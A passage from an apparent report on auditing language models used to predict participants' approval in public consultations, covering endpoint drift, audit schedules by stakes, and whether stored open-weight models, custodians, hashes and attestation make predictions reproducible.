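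These figures depend on strong assumptions. Endpoints probably change at different rates, in which case the average rate understates the chance that a given endpoint stays the same. For example, if half of the endpoints never changed and the other half changed 1.72 times a year, the average would still be 0.86, but 59% of all endpoints would go a year without a change instead of 42%. Clustered changes have a similar effect. However, the tracking covered only large, sudden shifts, so smaller ones would add to the rate. Planned shutdowns are a separate matter because their dates are known.

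Most importantly, the tracking measured the response to the letter "x", not predicted approval. Many of the detected changes may not have noticeably affected a consultation. If one in five would have mattered, the rate of relevant changes falls to 0.17 a year, and the chance of none in twelve months rises to 84%. Nobody has measured that proportion, so organisers should use these numbers to decide how often to run cheap checks, not to predict when an audit will fail.

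### Cost and routine

Frequent checking is inexpensive because most of an audit's cost comes from collecting people's answers, and most checks don't need new ones. Running the panel weekly at $3 a run costs about $156 a year.

Investigating a false alarm can cost more than running the queries. A weekly panel with a 5% threshold produces two or three false alarms a year. If the organisers act only when an immediate repeat also raises an alarm, and the two runs are independent, that falls to about one in eight years. The repeat also makes real changes easier to miss. A panel that detects a certain change 80% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time, though it would have another chance the following week.

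Audits may also become a formality, and New York's experience suggests that a deadline alone does not prevent this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. This finding concerns enforcement, so it does not show that the bias audits themselves were poor.

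Organisers can reduce this risk by doing fewer full audits and allowing any of them to stop a selection. New York's definition of independence is worth borrowing. It excludes auditors who helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Whoever decides whether a model has failed should not need the consultation to finish on time.

Repeating the same measurement can also hide a problem. Facchini cites research on ride-sharing platforms after they changed what drivers could see before accepting a request. Discrimination disappeared from acceptances, where earlier studies had found it, but reappeared in later cancellations. A full re-audit of a predictor should therefore keep the old measures for comparison and add new statements or a new measure, such as each group's refusal rate.

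### A schedule by stakes

The following schedule is only an illustration. At every level, the audit also ends when the provider replaces, redirects or shuts down the model.

| | Exploratory use | Advisory use | Decisive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Organisers sort early drafts | A council receives the slate and can reject it | The selected text takes effect without a further vote |
| Longest life of an audit | 12 months | 3 months | One selection |
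| Regular checks | Panel every month | Panel every week and just before the selection | Panel every week and just before and after the selection, plus a random sample of participants who rate the leading statements |
| After a repeated alarm | Continue, but mark the results as provisional | Hold back the slate until the model passes a re-audit | Stop the selection until the model passes, or decide on human ratings alone |
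| People to inform | Organisers and auditor | Also the commissioner and the council | Also the participants and the public |
| Earlier results in doubt | Add a note to the record | Rerun the selection and send the council any correction | Rerun the selection, and let people rate both texts if it changes |

Three months is a compromise for advisory use. At the overall rate in the tracking data, an endpoint has about a four in five chance of going that long without a large shift, and the weekly panel is meant to catch any that occur. If the result is close, the organisers should apply the rules for the next level up, because a small shift is enough to reverse a close result.

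A small check is enough when the provider reports a change in serving but keeps the same model. The auditor can resend the original audit's queries and compare the new predictions with the saved ones. If they pass an equivalence test, overall and in each group, the old accuracy figures still hold for the original ratings, because measured accuracy depends only on the predictions and people's ratings. The auditor then doesn't need to collect new ratings. The selection should also stay the same when the auditor reruns it on the saved candidates. A replacement model needs the full audit even if it passes this check, because it may treat new statements differently.

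Anyone who relies on the results should be able to see which audit supports them. New York employers have to publish a summary of the latest bias audit before using a tool and keep it online for at least six months after the last use. The people running a consultation could do the same and add the model's identifier, the audit's expiry date and any alarms since the audit.

When an alarm proves justified, the decisions made since the last successful check are in doubt. If the panel passed on 5 May and failed on 12 May, the organisers have to review one week of selections. Without a panel, they would have to review every selection since the audit. Saved responses from the live run can narrow the period further.

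The organisers should not automatically cancel decisions made with the changed model, since it may have predicted people's views better than the audited one. They can first repeat each selection with the audited version, if it still runs, or with its saved predictions. If the same statements win, the decision can stand with a note in the record. If different statements win, or the audited version's predictions are unavailable, a fresh random sample of participants should rate the adopted text and its closest competitors. If the adopted text is already in force as a rule, the organisers also have to decide whether to suspend it in the meantime, based on how much harm a few more weeks under the wrong rule could do.

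## Whether open-weight models make consultations easier to audit

Audits of hosted models lapse at inconvenient times because the provider decides when the model changes. Organisers who use an open-weight model can decide this themselves, since they can keep using the same weights file. How much this helps an auditor depends on who runs the model and what else they keep the same.

### What a stored copy makes possible

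The organisers download the weights, compute their hash and store them with the code and prompts. Years later, an auditor can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the same, then rerun the original queries and compare the new predictions with the saved ones. The developer can stop offering the model but cannot delete other people's copies. If Fish and colleagues had used an open-weight model and named the exact version, anyone with suitable hardware could still check their 86.7% figure after January 2027.

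*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) describes a team that could not reproduce its own first results while revising a paper, probably because the provider had changed the model. Storing a copy of the model solves this problem.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that closed models weaken scientific conclusions in three ways. The versioning problem is that the same name may later refer to a different system, so a past result is weak evidence of how the model will behave later. The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't separate the language model from the system prompts, filters and other components around it. The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns text and sometimes a few log probabilities, but never the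 full set.

Versioning matters most for a consultation. An auditor can check whether predictions match people's answers by testing the whole service, without knowing which component produced the predictions, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that such a test could be sound if the version were fixed. Credit assignment matters when predictions for one group get worse and the auditor wants to find the cause. With open weights, the auditor can run the model without any filter and see whether the problem remains. Restricted information affects the discriminative query because an API that returns only the five most likely tokens leaves at least two of the seven possible ratings out of the average. An open-weight model gives a probability for all seven.

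McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for psychology in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*. They recommend standard reporting practices and a preference for open models, and the evidence below supports asking for both.

A local model also keeps the test secret, since neither the held-out ratings nor the participants' written views leave the auditor's own computer.

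### The same prompt, sent more than once

In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues measured how often models repeat their answers at a temperature of 0. The four tasks were to summarise a scientific abstract in three sentences, extract five facts from it, revise a summary over three turns, and extract the facts with the help of a background passage. Most models received 10 or 30 abstracts, usually five times each. Three small open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) ran locally, while GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Perplexity Sonar ran through APIs. The study made 4,104 calls, including control runs.

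*Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports in its abstract that the local models reproduced their own output 95.6% of the time and the API models 22.1%. The supplement defines this score as the share of abstracts for which all five answers match, but it also gives a score of 0.644 for individual abstracts, which could only score 0 or 1 under that definition. With ten answers per abstract, 29 matching pairs out of 45 would give 0.644, so the score is probably the share of answer pairs that match.

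The two averages hide large differences between APIs. DeepSeek Chat scored 80% on extraction, and Rover and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and the local Mistral model on summaries. Perplexity Sonar scored between 1% and 10%, but it searches the web before answering, so its input can change between calls.

Model size may also explain part of the gap, because every local model had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were fully consistent at temperature 0, while a model with 120 billion was consistent only 12.5% of the time. Rover and colleagues also ran Llama 3 8B on Together AI's servers to separate the effect of hosting from that of the choice of model. They conclude that complex production infrastructure causes the variation, not cloud hosting itself. That comparison used one small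 model and ten abstracts, so it is weak evidence about large models.

The 22.1% does not estimate how many predicted approvals would stay the same, because a single changed word makes two summaries count as different. The summaries that differed still had nearly the same meaning. A discriminative query uses the probabilities of a single digit, which may shift slightly without changing any decision.

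In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used a task closer to a rating query. They had eight open-weight models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. OpenRouter passed the requests to 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. When the researchers ran the models on their own hardware at temperature 0, the labels were perfectly reproducible.

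A sentence fails this test if just one of its 100 labels is unusual, so the low figures don't mean that most labels were unreliable. If every call had a 1% chance of returning an unusual label, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the sentences would pass. The more useful finding for an organiser is that, for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so staying with one host would not have removed that variation.

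### When another company runs the weights

Most organisations that use open-weight models rent access to them, so they face many of the same problems as users of closed models. In the tracking of 189 endpoints, 34 of the 37 suspected changes were on open-weight models.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) kept both the host and the numerical precision fixed throughout the study, because a switch halfway through would have looked like an effect of the experiment. Keeping the precision fixed isn't always possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq, another host, does not disclose its precision for the same weights.

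An open-weight model's performance can differ greatly between hosts. Willison reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same competition mathematics problems on different hosts. The model scored 93.3% on six hosts, 83.3% on Amazon, 80.0% on Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which specialises in compressing models. An organiser who audited the model on one host and ran the consultation on another could have used a much weaker predictor under the same name.

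A host can also replace the weights. Abraham and Bucknall point out that, according to Groq's documentation, requests for older Llama names move automatically to newer versions. A hosted open-weight model solves the versioning problem only if the host keeps serving the same weights in the same way, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that companies offering cheap access to such models "all resolve the versioning problem".

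Even so, a hosted open-weight model is easier to check than a closed one, because the auditor can run the original weights elsewhere and compare the outputs. The comparison has to be statistical, because a mismatch doesn't prove that the host substituted another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sent 100 queries to several API services and to local copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the outputs never matched exactly, even though the software always chose the most likely token. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues used to compare hosts with Meta's published weights, allows for this noise.

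Replicate, a model host, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and lets users call old versions by their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that a deployment is identical to the one already tested. This is a stronger commitment than a dated name, but users still rely on Replicate to run the files that the hash describes. The hash also doesn't show how busy the server is or which other requests share a batch.

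### What a weight hash leaves out

Two runs with identical weights can give different predictions if anything else in the system differs.

| Component | How it can change the result | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A reworded instruction shifts the ratings | The full text and its hash |
| Input data | Someone corrects or removes a participant's answers | The dated data file and its hash |
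| Software | An update splits text into tokens differently | The whole software environment, including the tokenizer |
| Hardware | Another processor adds numbers in a different order | The model of processor and its driver version |
| Settings | A new default changes the precision or switches on reasoning | Every value, including defaults |

Even careful researchers can fail to record some of the details needed to repeat a run. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) includes hashes of its input files and a list of software versions, but its launch records lack the driver versions, full hashes of the weights and a single fixed revision of one model, Qwen3 14B. The researchers also had to keep an old tokenizer setting to reproduce another model's results exactly. When they processed four prompts at a time instead of one, seven of eight test cases no longer matched, so they abandoned the faster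 method.

Other work on the same computer can have a similar effect. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), two small models repeated their answers exactly at temperature 0 when the server handled one request at a time. When the server also handled other traffic, four of twelve test conditions produced more than one distinct answer in 20 attempts. Restarting the server can also change the answers. According to *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, the serving software vLLM sets aside memory based on how much is free when it starts, which alters how it groups prompts. Rover and colleagues attribute some of the mismatches in their local runs to the first answer after a model had loaded.

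Organisers can avoid most of this noise by running a few warm-up queries, discarding the results, and then running the real queries one at a time on an otherwise idle computer. They can then expect the results to repeat exactly or almost exactly on that machine. An auditor with different hardware can't expect this, so they should compare predicted approvals within a stated tolerance and check whether the selection stays the same.

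*Reproducible Output*, the guide to a tool for local models, describes how the tool computes one hash from the model's identifier, prompt and settings, and another from the output. Two people can compare these hashes to check whether they ran the same query and got the same answer. Because the identifier is only a name, the record also needs a hash of the weights. The complete records that Rover and colleagues kept took only about 4 kilobytes and 25 milliseconds per call, so 50,000 queries would need around 200 megabytes.

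### Who should hold the copy

Open weights remove the provider's control over the model but give more control to the organisation running the consultation, which can change its own predictor more easily than any provider could. Its staff could swap the weights, edit the prompt or try several versions and keep the one with the most convenient result. They might do so with good intentions, for example to fix a formatting error a day before the selection.

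An independent custodian, such as a university, an audit office or an election authority, can limit this risk. Before the consultation, the organisers give the custodian the weights, code, prompts and settings, and publish a hash of the package. Once participants have answered, the custodian also receives the input data and either runs the selection itself or reruns the organisers' queries. Having the custodian run the selection gives stronger protection, because the organisers never see results from alternative versions to choose from.

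A custodian who only checks afterwards should rerun every query. In the earlier example with groups A and B, changing six predictions out of 200 reversed the result. A random check of 20 queries would miss all six 53% of the time. Checking all 200 takes almost no extra effort with a stored model.

The custodian needs its own copy of the participants' original answers, or at least a hash of them taken at submission. Otherwise the organisers could alter the answers before handing them over, and the rerun would reproduce the altered result. Participants also have to consent to this sharing.

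### Accuracy and cost

An auditable predictor is of little use if it predicts badly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, whose work on exaggerated group differences appeared earlier, also compared how well two closed Claude models and two open-weight Llama models predicted individual survey answers. The models received only demographic facts about each person. They gave either a single answer or a probability for each option. When they gave probabilities, the most likely option counted as the prediction. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly.

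| Predictor | US survey, single answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, single answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 49.6 | 50.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9 | 58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

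The larger Llama roughly matched the closed models, while the smaller one was clearly worse on the US survey. On the world survey, 85% of the smaller model's replies were invalid when it was asked for probabilities, so its 18.2% figure means little. Choosing a small model may therefore reduce accuracy more than choosing an open one.

None of the four models beat the lookup, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The lookup is easy to store and rerun, but it needs other people's answers to the same question, and a consultation has none for newly written statements. The comparison also does not show how the models would do with a participant's own words, and newer closed models may have a larger lead. Organisers should test candidate models on their own held-out ratings and apply the margin they would use for a successor model, both overall and for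 each group.

The hardware needed depends mainly on memory. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model need about 16 gigabytes and fit on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need about 140 gigabytes, which requires several data-centre processors. Processing the prompts takes more memory. Storing the larger model's weights at 4 bits reduces them to about 35 gigabytes but may change its predictions, so the audit has to test the version that the consultation will use.

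Running a model locally is unlikely to save a consultation money. A consultation with 100 participants and 500 candidate statements would need 50,000 queries. If each query contains 1,500 tokens, the input would cost about $150 with GPT-6 Sol or $7.50 with GPT-6 Luna at the September 2026 prices mentioned earlier. The main cost of a local model is paying someone who can install it, secure it and keep the records.

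Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this barrier but reply that cheap experiments have little value if nobody can rely on the conclusions. They point to two free services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, which give researchers access to the internal workings of open models. A city would more likely need a university partner or a commercial host.

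### How a frozen model ages

A stored model contains no information about events after its training. Suppose a city merges two transport agencies in 2027 and participants then consider a proposal to give the new agency control of parking. A model trained in 2025 would have to infer what the agency does from its name. Participants' written answers may supply some of the missing information. The organisers could also add a short description of the agency to every prompt, but that would change the predictor and require a new audit. A slanted description could also shift the predictions.

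A model's assumptions about groups also date from its training. If a scandal turns a party's supporters against a policy they used to favour, the frozen model may keep predicting support from anyone who mentions that party. Including a person's recent ratings in the prompt can partly correct this. None of the studies described here measures how quickly a frozen predictor loses accuracy, so organisers can't use them to decide how long a model is safe to use and have to test it on new ratings.

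Closed snapshots age in the same way, but organisers eventually have to choose a newer model when the provider retires the old one. Organisers who store an open-weight model themselves can keep using it indefinitely, so its audit still needs an expiry date, even if no part of the system has changed.

An old model does remain useful for checking whether a newer one has memorised published ratings.

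### Options between open and closed

Organisers who prefer a closed model can still make it easier to audit.

| Option | What it can show | What remains a matter of trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model run beside the closed one | Whether a shift began in the organisers' own data and code | Which model is right about people | Usable now |
| Old versions kept for auditors | How the audited version does on new ratings | That the provider serves the same version in the same way | Technically simple, rarely guaranteed |
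| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights a protected computer loaded | The chip maker and the security of the chip | On sale from some cloud services |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular set of weights produced an answer | That the proof covers every relevant component | Mostly research for large models |

An auditor can use a locally run open model as a control. Suppose the closed model's average prediction for group B falls from 4.10 to 3.85 between two runs of the panel, while the open model's average stays at 4.02. If both models receive their prompts from the same files and code, the closed service has probably changed. If both averages fall, the auditor should look first for an edited prompt or altered data. The auditor can't use the control to recover the old closed version or determine which predictions are better.

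Continued access to old versions would help more with re-audits, because the auditor could test the original predictor on new people and statements. Michaelov and colleagues ask closed providers to let users specify an exact version, to keep that version available for a reasonable period, and to give credible assurances that they will do both. They know of no closed provider that does all of this. Anthropic's promise to preserve its weights meets part of the need, and giving auditors access would be a natural addition.

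Hardware attestation relies on a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker built in. The auditor saves the signed hash during the audit and compares it with the one from the live run. A match shows that the same program was running, provided that the hash covers the weights and nobody has broken the chip's protection.

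To use cryptographic proofs, the provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced the answer from the prompt. A provider that secretly switched models could not produce a valid proof under the old commitment. Creating a proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, so the method is impractical for tens of thousands of queries to a large model.

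Both methods can miss a filter that blocks a query before it reaches the protected program, and neither shows that the predictions are accurate. No provider on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard offers outsiders such verification, so an organiser who wants it would have to negotiate it with a provider or run an open-weight model on rented hardware that supports attestation.

### Which choice suits which consultation

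For exploratory work, a pinned hosted model with saved responses is usually enough. If the model changes, the organisers lose little by sorting the drafts again.

When a council can reject the slate, the organisers should test an open and a closed model on the same held-out ratings. If the open model is within the margin for every group, its repeatability is a good reason to prefer it. If it is outside the margin for any group, they can use the closed model and keep the open one as a control. Repeatability doesn't justify choosing a model that misjudges a minority, because it would repeat the same errors in every run.

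The case for open weights held by an independent custodian is strongest when a consultation's result takes effect directly. Such a consultation still needs participants to rate the leading statements themselves, because a perfect rerun confirms only what the model predicted. If no open model passes the audit, those ratings should decide the result.

Keeping the same stored model also helps consultations that repeat every year, because a change in the results then can't come from a new model. The organisers can switch to a newer model when the old one fails on current ratings, after running both on the same answers for at least one year.

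If a consultation is about the conduct of an AI company, the organisers should avoid models hosted by that company. Its open-weight models are safer because the company can't alter a stored copy after the audit, but it could have trained them to favour its policies before release. An open-weight model from a developer with no stake in the outcome avoids both problems. A small organisation without technical staff can ask a university to run one, or rent it from a host that identifies versions by hash. If it rents the model, it can compare a sample of the host's answers with those from a local copy.
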